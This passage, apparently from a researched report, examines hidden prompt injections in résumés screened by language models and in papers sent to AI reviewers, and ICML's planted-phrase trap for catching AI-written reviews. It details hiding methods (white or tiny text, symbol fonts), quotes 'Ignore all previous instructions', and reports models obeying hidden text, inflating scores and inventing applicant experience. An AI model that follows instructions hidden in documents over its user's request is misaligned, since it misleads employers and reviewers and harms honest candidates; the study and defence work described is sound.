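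The standard version invented experience with Python, which a recruiter could easily check. The version that reasons before answering made a more persuasive case for the same bad choice. It stuck more closely to the CV, writing that a native German speaker would fit smoothly into an office in Mannheim and that the stronger candidate's research was too narrow. When Wirth tried a more elaborate command, though, the reasoning version exposed the exaggeration by writing that the applicant's basic skills had been "reframed as" something better.

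Wirth's study is a small set of demonstrations on one family of models, so it can't show how often any of this happens. Akdemir and Levy's results don't settle whether reasoning helps. The reasoning model o4-mini was the most resistant in their test, but another reasoning model, o3-mini, did worse than gpt-4.1, which doesn't reason.

Neither Roy and colleagues nor Wirth tested the strongest commercial models of 2026. The closest evidence is from tests of grading student answers, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted most direct instructions. The best current models would probably resist most of the stock phrases, but an employer who screens thousands of résumés has a reason to choose a cheaper model.

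### Do screening models prefer machine-written résumés?

An applicant can also influence a language model without hiding anything, by having one write the application. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés written by people before such tools were common and had several models write a new opening summary for each. A model then compared its own summary with a human-written one for the same person and picked the one it rated stronger.

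The larger models nearly always picked their own summaries over human-written ones. After statistical controls for features such as length, tone and wording, they chose their own 67 to 82 percentage points more often than the human ones. GPT-4o's 82-point gap means it would choose its own summary in about 91 of 100 pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose their own summaries even where human judges preferred the person's version. For some models, the preference was weaker when they had only polished the applicant's text, but it didn't disappear.

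"Self-preference" may be the wrong name for much of this, because a model that favours fluent machine prose in general would also prefer its own summary to a person's. In comparisons between models, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries, but GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's more often than its own.

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Five candidates each appeared twice, once with a summary written by a human and once with one written by the screening model, and competed for four interview places. The versions with machine-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. But every candidate had a rival with the same qualifications, so style was unusually likely to decide the outcome.

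Models' preference for their own writing looks much smaller in a newer study that let the screening model see the whole CV. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 500 pairings of candidates and jobs, then had nine of those models score the applications from 1 to 10. With the CV visible, the strongest self-preference was 0.22 of a point, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had essentially none. By comparison, the stronger half of the candidates scored 2.25 points higher than the weaker half on their CVs alone.

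Even so, small differences can matter near a cut-off. For each job, about two of the 25 stronger candidates would have dropped out of the top half even if everyone had used the same model, because scores vary. In the worst pairing, where the stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B, a small free model, and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, another 1.8 dropped out. Pagan and colleagues compared only machine-written letters, so their study can't show how much someone who writes without AI would lose.

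Polishing a résumé with AI isn't guaranteed to help. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) lists AI-polished prose among the changes that made screening results most unstable, but this instability doesn't mean that scores always went up.

Using a model to describe a real work history more clearly is honest, and it may also make the résumé easier for a human recruiter to read. Choosing a model because the employer screens with the same one is different, since the choice is not evidence of the applicant's ability. Few applicants could do this, because they rarely know which model the employer uses. The advantage over a rival who uses another good model also seems small.

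Jana Procházková, HR director at the Prague software company Applifting, makes a similar distinction in Expats.cz's *Job seekers in Czechia are hiding secret AI prompts in their CVs* (2026). She encourages applicants to use AI as a productivity tool but considers attempts to trick the screening software "something different". Her recruiters had found a hidden instruction in a candidate's CV when they reformatted it.

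Widespread polishing can still do harm without tricking a machine if it makes applications harder to tell apart. Pagan and colleagues cite Galdin and Silbert's study of the job site Freelancer.com, which found that AI writing tools had made written applications much less informative and that employers hired high-ability workers 19% less often as a result.

### Did the hidden prompt get them the interview?

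Some applicants are sure that their hidden instructions worked. In 2025, Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, added a hidden line calling him "exceptionally well qualified" to his résumé and uploaded it to Indeed. He got five interview invitations within days, according to The Star. At least one recruiter found the line and rejected him.

It is unclear whether the line caused any of the five invitations. Uploading a new résumé makes it visible to recruiters who haven't seen it before, so Razak might have got some of them anyway. The article doesn't establish that a language model read his résumé or that the recruiters who invited him relied on one.

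A recent graduate had more success after she hid instructions in her résumé, and a medical business eventually hired her as a behavioural technician. Her account is stronger because she could compare two batches of applications. But she sent one batch after the other, so the employers, vacancies and time of year may all have differed.

In August 2026, a Reddit user reported that, after months of failure, they got an interview less than 24 hours after hiding a command in their résumé. An employment lawyer retold the story in Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to*, and wrote "Who knows" about whether the prompt was responsible. That seems right, because so many people apply for jobs that someone is bound to get an interview soon after changing their résumé.

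To test this properly, researchers would send similar applications to many employers and randomly choose which ones contained the instruction. None of these studies did that. The laboratory results make it plausible that a hidden line sometimes gets an applicant an interview, but they can't confirm that it did so for Razak, the graduate or the Reddit user.

### The applicants' defence

Razak defended the trick by pointing to the recruitment agencies that use AI to screen CVs. "If it's OK for them, then surely it's OK for me," he said. Oliver saw nothing wrong with it either and said applicants "just need that first chance" because no human was reviewing their applications.

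This argument has some merit. An employer who lets software reject people without telling them has weak grounds to complain about applicants' conduct, and an applicant whom the software has wrongly passed over may have no practical way to appeal. If that applicant could do the job, a hidden line addressed to the model might only correct the software's mistake.

Gaming the ranking harms other candidates as well as the employer, because one candidate can rise only if others fall. When a single résumé in Baxi and colleagues' equal pool rose by about four places, the other nine fell by almost half a place each on average, which could cost the person just above the cut-off an interview. Those nine candidates had submitted good-faith résumés to the same software and had no part in automating the screening.

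The instruction also does nothing to correct unfair screening, and any "first chance" it gives Oliver comes at the expense of someone else who needed one too. In the mixed pool, it helped the less experienced candidates most.

Akdemir and Levy suggest a more defensible alternative: a visible paragraph that asks for a fair evaluation. They compare it to formatting a name so that it doesn't reveal demographic information. In their view, applicants act unethically when they hide instructions from human reviewers or try to impose their own preferences on the matching system. They group the commands they tested with falsified credentials.

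A successful command can also attract attention. Ondřej Šebela, head of the Czech recruitment company Talentiq, told Expats.cz that recruiters take a closer look as soon as a CV doesn't match the AI's glowing assessment.

Akdemir and Levy would rather make the injection fail than punish the applicant, who may be desperate or may not know the text is there.

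## Hidden instructions to AI reviewers of papers

Journals and conferences are supposed to send each paper to several researchers in the same field, who recommend whether to accept it, and many forbid these reviewers to use AI. Scientists therefore usually can't argue, as job applicants who hide instructions in their résumés can, that the recipient chose to let software do the reading. A hidden instruction in a paper has an effect only if a reviewer gives the file to a language model, often in breach of the rules, and some authors have defended their hidden text on that ground.

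### Seventeen preprints that asked for praise

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reports that a July 2025 search of arXiv, a website for preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), found 17 that contained hidden instructions asking AI tools for good reviews. The instructions were one to three sentences long, in white or extremely small letters. Most of the papers were in computer science. Their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University.

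The journal Nature independently found 18 preprints with hidden instructions, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Nature's count of institutions is probably higher than Nikkei's because Nature included every author's affiliation and Nikkei only the lead author's.

The authors reacted very differently. An associate professor at KAIST called the hidden prompt inappropriate and said the team would withdraw its paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where it was due to appear that month. A Waseda professor defended the practice as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers* (Wu, 2025) reports that a computer scientist at Dalhousie University in Canada, who had co-authored two of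 the papers, said a colleague had inserted the prompts without his knowledge.

Universities mostly promised to look into the hidden prompts. KAIST said it had not known about them and would draw up guidelines on using AI. The Stevens Institute of Technology said it was reviewing a faculty member's paper under its policies. The National University of Singapore said that a paper by its researchers had been withdrawn from peer review and the online version corrected, according to The Star's *‘Give a positive review’* (2025). But arXiv keeps old versions, and the prompt was still in version 2 a few days later. An AI tool that summarises the literature could still read it long after the review the authors wrote it for.

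### Copied wording

Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, repeated the search on 7 July 2025 and found 18 papers, one more than Nikkei. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, sorts their prompts into four types:

| What the prompt asked for | Papers |
|---|---|
| A positive review | 10 |
| A recommendation to accept the paper | 3 |
| Both of these | 2 |
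| A review that followed a detailed outline | 3 |

The outline specified which strengths the model should emphasise and allowed only trivial weaknesses, such as the formatting of figures. Nature counted 186 words in one prompt, according to Techdirt's *Is Including Hidden AI Prompts In Academic Papers Gaming The Peer Review* (2025).

Lin's table contains only six different wordings for the 18 papers. Seven papers had the same two sentences, and the prompts that asked for both things joined two of the other texts. Authors evidently copied from one another or from a common source. Nature traced some of the wording to a November 2024 post on X by Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia. Lorraine suggested hiding "some extra guidance for the LLM" in papers that were getting harsh AI-written reviews, and compared ChatGPT's reviews of a paper with and without the extra line.

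Lin's search method may exaggerate how uniform the prompts are, because searching for phrases such as "give a positive review" finds copies of a known prompt much more easily than one that an author has written from scratch. Still, there is at least one account of someone copying the post. BestHub's *Hidden Prompt Scandal* reports a research group's explanation that a visiting student took the post seriously and put the prompt into a conference submission without understanding the ethical problem.

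Lin describes the 18 papers as a lower bound, not an estimate of how common the practice is. An author has most to gain from a hidden prompt during peer review and can delete it before posting the paper publicly. Most conference submissions are confidential, so outsiders can find only the prompts that authors forgot or didn't bother to remove. Lin found no hidden prompts on four preprint sites for other fields, including bioRxiv and medRxiv, or in published papers. The practice may have been largely confined to computer science, or authors elsewhere may have removed the prompts before making their papers public.

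ICML, which had access to the submissions themselves, checked its 2025 papers and found "a handful of cases" among those it had already accepted, according to its *Publication Ethics*. ICML calls the investigation preliminary and gives no figure for rejected papers. Some of these cases may also be among Lin's 18, since the KAIST paper was due to appear at ICML.

### Does the hidden text reach the model?

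A hidden instruction can fail because some software doesn't pass it on to the language model. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested this by placing white or tiny text above a paper's title. ChatGPT's website read both kinds, but Google's Gemini website read neither, apparently because it worked from pictures of the pages.

In two reports, Gemini may have seemed to resist hidden instructions only because it never received the hidden text. DocCheck's *Positive Reviews ein KI-nderspiel*, a German article, mentions tests in which ChatGPT followed hidden instructions while Claude and Gemini did not. Lin found that hidden prompts made no difference when the reviewer explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments, but the conversation Lin links to took place in Gemini.

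### One sentence and ten models

Hidden instructions got their reputation for working from a 2024 experiment by Ye and colleagues. Lin reports that injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99 in that experiment. Newer models vary widely in how they respond to such text.

Keuper had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, another large machine-learning conference. The instructions resembled those a careless reviewer might give, though they included the fact that ICLR accepts fewer than a quarter of papers. Keuper then repeated the reviews with a sentence at the start of each paper calling it "a really good paper" and a request for high scores, and again with the opposite message. The table gives the share of papers that selected models rated "borderline accept" or better. Human reviewers gave such ratings 43% of the time.

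| Model | No added text | Added praise | Added criticism | Invalid scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% | 70% |

Hidden text asking for criticism took Gemini 2.5 Pro from accepting nearly every paper to accepting none. Text asking for praise had less room to change the acceptance rate, because most of these models already accepted nearly everything. Keuper concludes that authors don't need to break the rules to counter AI reviewers, since the reviews will mostly be positive anyway. That goes a little too far, because a hidden prompt can also turn a borderline accept into a strong one, which the acceptance rate doesn't measure.

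Llama and DeepSeek look resistant to the injected instruction, apparently because they follow instructions poorly. They also often failed to follow the reviewer's instructions, giving scores that don't exist on ICLR's form, such as 4. Keuper speculates that models become easier to manipulate as they get better at following instructions.

### What the reviewer asked for

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, also tested GPT-5-mini and found a much smaller effect. They used 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, another large conference in the field. They set up their simulated reviewer more carefully than Keuper did, telling the model to be critical and giving it, for each possible score, a reference paper that every human reviewer had given that score. They hid their text with an altered font that made it look like something harmless to a person.

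The widely copied request for a positive review raised GPT-5-mini's average score only from 6.86 to 7.21 and barely changed the strengths and weaknesses in its reviews. Repeating the request up to nine times didn't help.

More specific instructions worked better. When the hidden instruction was to give a score of 10, GPT-5-mini gave 30% of the papers a 10, which it never did without that instruction. When the instruction was to list only one weakness, 30% of the reviews listed just one. With the same instructions, the older GPT-4o-mini gave 57% of the papers a 10 and listed a single weakness in 81% of its reviews. These percentages are more worrying than the 0.35 rise in the average score, but a 10 with hardly any criticism might make the other reviewers suspicious.

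The reviewer's own instructions could change the scores more than the general hidden prompt did. On the ICLR papers, without any injection, the model gave 66% of papers a score of 8 when it had no reference papers and 50% when it had them. When the researchers instead told it to act as the harshest reviewer on the committee, it gave only 7% an 8. Most of the others got a 6, which is still a borderline accept on ICLR's scale.

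Differences in the reviewers' instructions may therefore explain part of the gap between Keuper's result and Zhu's. The wording of the hidden text probably matters too. Developers can train a model to resist the notorious phrase "Ignore all previous instructions". Keuper's sentence contained no such phrase, and because it came at the start of the message, the model could have mistaken it for the reviewer's own opinion.

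Zhu and colleagues also confirm that AI reviewers can be too generous even without hidden instructions. GPT-5-mini's scores averaged 1.16 points higher than those of human reviewers, and the gap was widest for weak papers. By their calculation, 479 of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected would have scored high enough for acceptance. This overstates the problem, because they set the cut-off at 5, low enough that at least 95% of the accepted papers passed with their human scores. Many rejected papers presumably also had human scores above 5.

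### Newer models

Several of the same researchers ran a broader test the next year. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025, then hid the standard request for a positive review once at the top of each paper. They measured the effect only on papers that a model had originally scored below 8 ("accept" on ICLR's scale).

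The table shows their results for six of the models on the ICLR 2025 papers. The last column is the share of papers that scored below 8 multiplied by the share of those that the hidden text raised to 8 or higher.

| Model | Below 8 without hidden text | Of these, score rose | Of these, reached 8 | Share of all papers lifted to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.7% | 25.8% | 25.8% | 15% |
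| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.3% | 74.5% | 65.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 74.3% | 62.6% | 8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.3% | 14.3% | 7.0% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 8.8% | 3.8% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 7.3% | 0.4% | under 1% |

Without the hidden text, the Gemini models already gave about 86% of all papers an 8 or higher, so there were few lower scores to raise. As a share of all papers, the hidden text raised the scores of only slightly more with Gemini 3 Flash than with GPT-5-mini. Among papers first scored below 8, however, the Gemini models look by far the easiest to manipulate.

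GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the instruction well. Some of the small rises in their scores may not be due to the hidden text, because a model can score the same paper differently each time. The hidden text seemed to soften the criticism in about a third of GPT-5.4's reviews, but Li and colleagues don't report how often criticism increased, so this too may be partly random variation.

GPT-5.4's result also undermines Keuper's idea that better instruction-following makes a model easier to manipulate. Developers can apparently train a capable model to distinguish the user's instructions from those in a document, at least for a phrase this well known. In a separate test on Gemini 3 Flash, Li and colleagues found that the wording of the hidden text mattered more than its position or how often it was repeated, and that the strongest version almost completely determined the outcome. A model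 that resists the standard sentence might therefore still follow a different one.

The results also varied by conference, even for the same model. The hidden text raised 96.4% of GPT-4o-mini's lower scores on NeurIPS 2022 papers, but 25.8% on ICLR 2025 papers. Differences in rating scale can't be the main reason, because the figure was 91.9% for ICLR 2023, which used the same scale as ICLR 2025.

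### Systems built for reviewing

An AI review system can have one or more models read a paper several times, or write separate reviews and combine them. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems, including a new one from their company, Sakana AI. They inserted text in the style of Ye and colleagues after the conclusions of 50 rejected papers and compared the scores with and without it.

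| System | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's new system | 6.44 | 6.70 |
| AI Reviewer | 6.68 | 8.00 |
| AgentReview | 5.68 | 6.11 |
| LLM-Review | 6.88 | 9.30 |

LLM-Review doesn't give scores, so another model estimated them from the text of its reviews. The new system's average score, estimated in the same way, rose from 7.30 to 8.00.

The small rise in the new system's average score is misleading. Its scores became much more spread out after the manipulation because it noticed the injected text in eight of the 50 papers and treated most of these cases as serious ethical violations. If those eight papers averaged a score of 2, the other 42 would have averaged about 7.6, more than a point above the original average. The manipulation seems to have worked quite well on the papers where the system didn't notice it.

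Teo and colleagues give two possible reasons why the system noticed the injected instruction at all. It analyzes the paper before writing a review, and it uses Claude Sonnet 4, which receives each page as both text and an image. The injected words appear only in the text. In AI Reviewer, another model combines several reviews without seeing the injected instruction, which may limit the instruction's effect. AgentReview's scores nearly always fall between 4 and 6, so they hardly move for any reason.

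None of these four teams tested the strongest models of late 2026. Even Sakana's October 2026 paper uses models from 2025 or earlier. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the cheap or older models a busy reviewer might use than about the best available.

### What one inflated review could do

These experiments measure a model's review, but conferences base their decisions on several reviews and a senior researcher's judgement. If a paper has four reviewers and hidden text raises one score from 6 to 8, the average rises by half a point, which could matter near the cut-off. Zhu and colleagues mention a NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers, and one would have rejected about 57% of those the other accepted.

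A hidden instruction also has no effect unless a reviewer gives the paper to a chatbot. Research that Zhu and colleagues cite found that at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR were AI-assisted. If these were spread randomly, about half of all papers with four reviewers would get at least one. But many of those reviewers may have used a chatbot only to polish their own notes, without giving it the paper.

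Nobody has shown that the hidden prompts found in papers in 2025 helped any of those papers. ICML accepted a handful of papers with hidden prompts, but it could have accepted them on their merits.

### Was it a trap for lazy reviewers?

The Waseda professor defends the hidden text as a check on reviewers who break the rules. Since a person can't see the text, it affects only those who let AI read the paper. Timothée Poisot, a biologist at the University of Montreal, first reacted similarly to the Nikkei report, calling the idea "brilliant". Earlier that year, he had received a review that still contained a chatbot's offer of a version "with improved clarity and structure".

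Lin checks the wording of the prompts to test the defence that they were meant only to expose reviewers' use of AI. An author with that aim could hide an instruction that offers no advantage, such as one to review a completely different paper, and so catch any reviewer who submitted the result. The instructions in all 18 papers were instead for something that would help their authors.

A request for praise is also a poor way to catch reviewers who use AI. People write positive reviews too, so a favourable review doesn't show whether its writer used AI. Even an author who recognised the prompt's effect would have to give up a good review to report it.

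A better defence is that the authors hid the instructions to protect themselves, not to trap reviewers who used AI. Poisot argues that a negative review from a chatbot lets an algorithm damage a scientist's career. That is a fair complaint, and authors can't easily prove that a reviewer used AI. However, a hidden instruction telling the AI not to review the paper would protect them without asking for a favourable verdict.

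The evidence that AI reviewers are usually too generous further weakens this argument, though it doesn't apply to every model. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored ICLR 2025 papers about half a point lower than human reviewers did, so some authors may have faced an unusually harsh AI reviewer.

NUS pointed out that the prompts would not affect the outcome if reviewers didn't use AI. ICML rejects the idea that this excuses the authors. It compares them to an author who tries to bribe a reviewer, which is misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept bribes. The comparison answers the defence well because the reviewer's wrongdoing doesn't cancel the author's. It is less exact in that a reviewer who takes a bribe knows about it, while one who pastes a paper into a chatbot may not know that its authors have influenced the answer.

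Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia who found several of the papers, told the Washington Post that it was natural for authors to want to cheat when they knew that reviewers were cheating, but he still called the practice "disgraceful".

### What the venues forbid

ICML classes a hidden prompt as scientific misconduct if it is meant to get a favourable review from a language model. It allows hidden prompts meant only to detect AI use. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that conference organisers have since planted such prompts themselves, and that one NeurIPS reviewer initially blamed a paper's authors for them.

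In 2025, ICML found hidden prompts in some accepted papers. It contacted the authors and reported them to its board and oversight committee, but did not desk-reject the papers (turn them down without completing peer review). ICML judged that penalty too severe because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel.

ICML's rules for 2026 are stricter. ICML bans any attempt at prompt injection in its *Peer-review Ethics* and counts it among the abuses that can lead to "cascading" desk rejections, which can affect an author's other submissions. These rules no longer depend on reviewers being forbidden to use AI. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) describes two sets of reviewing rules, one of which permits language models, so an author who hides a prompt may be manipulating a reviewer who is allowed to use one.

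ICLR, by contrast, treats a hidden prompt as a form of collusion if it results in a positive AI-generated review. Collusion normally involves an agreement between two people, so the term fits poorly when the reviewer doesn't know the prompt exists. ICLR's definition also excludes prompts that fail, which ICML's rule covers. ICML's rule seems easier to enforce because organisers can find hidden text in a file without having to prove that it changed a review.

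Publishers' rules deal mainly with reviewers. In July 2025, Elsevier and Cell Press banned AI from peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. Lin also cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals in which 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% permitted some use and 22% gave no guidance. Zhu and colleagues noted in 2025 that many conferences and publishers had no explicit rule against authors hiding prompts.

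There is also disagreement about what to call the offence. Lin (2025) called it research misconduct in the first version of *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, but the published version calls it a "questionable research practice", a less serious category. American research agencies reserve "misconduct" for fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and Lin thinks the copied templates suggest that some authors were imitating others rather than planning a deception. The milder label seems fair for a student who copied a post without understanding it, but too lenient for someone who wrote a detailed outline of the review they wanted.

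The known consequences in 2025 came mostly from authors and their universities. Besides the KAIST and NUS papers, authors withdrew several others from conferences or asked arXiv to remove them, according to Smithsonian magazine.

### When the conference commissions the AI review

The trap defence fails when the organisers themselves use AI. For its 2026 conference (AAAI-26), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence arranged for every paper to receive an AI-generated review as well as human ones. Lin describes these reviews as detailed summaries with technical criticism and checks against earlier literature, but no scores. Senior committee members see them first, and the authors and other reviewers see them later.

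This arrangement gives authors one reason to find a hidden prompt more tempting, because a model will certainly read the paper whether or not a reviewer uses a chatbot. If every paper goes through the same system, a prompt that works on one submission may also work on many others. Reviewers acting alone use different models and instructions, so it is harder to write a prompt that works on all of them.

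On the other hand, the organisers control the whole process. They can choose a model that resists instructions in documents, give it pictures of the pages and screen every file before the model reads it. They can also add a request for praise to a sample of papers and measure how much the reviews change, as Higgins and Heilman did with padded exam answers. A conference that only bans AI can't take these steps with the chatbots its reviewers use in secret.

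Leaving the score out of AI reviews removes the easiest target for hidden instructions. But an author could still use hidden text to tell the model to omit serious weaknesses, which worked in 30% of Zhu and colleagues' reviews with GPT-5-mini. Human reviewers might notice the missing criticism if they had already written their own reviews, but reading a reassuring AI review first could make them less likely to look for it.

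## Hidden instructions used to catch reviewers who rely on AI

Lin argued that an author who only wanted to expose AI use could hide an instruction that gave the paper no advantage. In 2026 the organisers of ICML and NeurIPS hid such instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers, telling a language model to use certain phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the file to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form would submit those phrases, probably without noticing.

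### Drawing the phrases at random

ICML used a method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). A co-author, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, was ICML's scientific integrity chair in 2026.

To catch AI-written reviews, Rao and colleagues have the organisers make a long list of phrases, draw one at random for each paper and hide an instruction in the paper to include that phrase in the review. Honest reviewers may use some phrases from the list, but they don't know which one the organisers drew. The chance of a false match is therefore the number of listed phrases in the review divided by the number on the list. Rao and colleagues avoided the more obvious method of looking for a typical AI style because some people naturally write that way, and a detector would wrongly accuse them repeatedly.

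That chance has to be tiny when a conference checks tens of thousands of reviews. Rao and colleagues tested the search on 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024, where nobody had planted their phrases. One of their lists had 1,000 rare technical terms. The average review contained 4.7 of them, and about 0.4% contained the one term drawn for that review. At that rate, a conference of the same size would wrongly flag about 110 reviews. A list of almost 110,000 invented citations, each a surname and a year, produced no false matches.

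ICML built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each paper and hid an instruction in its PDF to include both in the review. It then searched the reviews for these pairs, and a person checked every match.

### The odds of a false accusation

A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains 170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2, or about 14.4 billion, different pairs. The chance of drawing any particular pair is therefore about one in 14.4 billion, which is below the limit of one in ten billion that ICML gives.

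The chance of a false accusation is higher than that, for two reasons. A review can contain more than two dictionary phrases by coincidence, and each extra phrase adds several pairs that might match. ICML also checked about 53,000 reviews by people who were not supposed to use language models, and each was another opportunity for a mistake. Adding up these chances gives an upper limit:

chance of any false match ≤ total dictionary pairs in all honest reviews ÷ 14.4 billion

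The family-wise error rate is the chance of wrongly flagging at least one review in the whole set. ICML reports it as 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, without showing the calculation. If each of the 53,000 reviews contained exactly one pair of dictionary phrases, the formula would give about 0.000004. The reported figure is about 27 times higher, which would fit reviews with about eight dictionary phrases each, because eight phrases make 28 pairs.

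Drawing only one phrase per paper would have made false matches much more likely. If honest reviews contain about eight dictionary phrases each, the expected number would have been 53,000 × 8 ÷ 170,000, or about 2.5. The human check might not have caught these, since an ordinary phrase in an ordinary review gives the checker little evidence of whether the match is false.

The error rate covers only matches that happen by chance. A reviewer who found the hidden text and quoted it in a complaint would also match, and the human check was meant to clear such reviewers.

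### What ICML found

ICML had two policies for its 2026 reviewers. One banned language models altogether. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own wording, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the ban, and did so for about 29% of main-track papers, according to Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. ICML punished only reviewers under the ban. It says they had all chosen the ban or agreed to follow either policy.

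The search found that 506 people had written 795 reviews that broke the ban, about 1% of all reviews at the conference and 1.5% of those under the ban. ICML deleted them. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool, along with everything they had written, because more than half of their reviews contained the planted phrases.

Reviewers who had submitted their own papers to the conference received the heavier penalty. ICML requires qualified authors to review other people's work in return for having theirs considered, and calls them reciprocal reviewers. Of the 506 people caught, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers tied to them, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration. ICML's announcement originally linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, but ICML corrected this on 26 March.

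ICML's policy had warned that reviewers who broke the rules could have their own papers desk-rejected. The penalty makes sense as a deterrent, since most researchers care more about losing a paper than about losing a reviewing job they were obliged to do. It is harder to justify as a punishment, because it also affects co-authors who may not have known how their colleague wrote reviews.

### How many reviewers the trap missed

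ICML said that the trap was easy to get around and might catch only the most careless reviewers. People knew about it for almost the entire review period. A reviewer could delete the hidden text, or remove odd phrases from the chatbot's answer. Others would avoid detection without trying, for example by writing a review themselves and asking a model to improve the English without giving it the paper that contains the instruction.

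Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the trap missed most of the reviewers who broke the ban. Several of the researchers, including Shah, had helped run the conference, so they had no obvious reason to make its enforcement look weak. The team surveyed reviewers anonymously in July 2026 and ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. The Pangram figures below cover only reviewers who were willing to accept either policy and were then randomly assigned one by ICML.

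| Measure | LLMs banned | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both planted phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who said they had used an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% |

Based on the survey, the trap caught roughly one offender in six. About 11,000 reviewers were under the ban, and the survey left out the 506 whom ICML had already caught. If 22.5% of the rest used a language model, the trap missed about 2,400 people. The survey respondents were volunteers, and an unusually large share had won awards for their work as reviewers. Adjusting for the awards barely changed the result (23.3%), but people who had broken the rules may have been less willing to answer or to admit it, in which case the trap caught an even smaller share.

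Pangram's result is weaker evidence. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* reports that all five detectors tested mistook some AI-polished reviews for AI-generated ones. Polishing with a language model also broke ICML's ban, but ICML allowed ordinary spelling and grammar checkers, and some of these may leave traces that a detector picks up. So Pangram's result doesn't show that half the reviewers cheated. The test also shows why ICML didn't punish anyone based on a detector's output alone. With tens of thousands of reviews, even a small error rate could lead to hundreds of false accusations.

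The trap also seems to have missed most language model use under the permissive policy, where more than nine in ten surveyed reviewers said they had used a model but only 2.9% of the reviews contained both phrases. The trap mostly detects text written by a model that was given the paper, and much of the reviewers' use was for other purposes. Across both policies, the most common uses were polishing the reviewer's own text (74% of those who used a model) and understanding the paper (67%).

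The sources disagree about which papers ICML marked. Kim and colleagues write that the hidden text was in papers reviewed under the ban, while ICML's announcement says it was in every paper. The announcement is probably right, because about 1,000 reviews under the permissive policy contained the phrases.

### What the trap shows about language models

Shortly before the submission deadline in January 2026, ICML tested whether leading models would follow its hidden instruction. Most followed it more than 80% of the time. ICML doesn't name the models but suggests that the result may depend on how each one reads a PDF.

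Rao and colleagues had found similar differences with older models. When they hid a request for an invented citation in white text, the models included it in 98.6% of reviews on average. A request for a technical term worked 95% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash but only 45% on OpenAI's o1-mini. When they wrote the instruction in a symbol font that people can't read, it nearly always worked on GPT-4o and almost never on Gemini.

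Asking the model to look for hidden text was a weak safeguard. GPT-4o detected the citation request in only 19% of papers and the other two kinds of instruction less often. In some cases, a model detected the instruction but still followed it when asked for a review.

ICML's test shows that, in early 2026, most leading models would still act on text that the user couldn't see and hadn't asked them to follow. It doesn't show that authors can get a good review from these models 80% of the time. A request to include a certain phrase is harmless, so a model has little reason to treat it as an attack. A request for praise conflicts with what the reviewer wants, and some of the models that Li and colleagues tested mostly ignored it.

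These traps may not work for long. In the July survey, several respondents praised ICML's trap but called it "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get around it. Kim and colleagues don't report a test of that claim. If it is true, a model that resists authors' hidden requests for praise may also ignore the organisers' phrases, and conferences will lose the trap as manipulated reviews become less of a problem.

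### The dispute at NeurIPS

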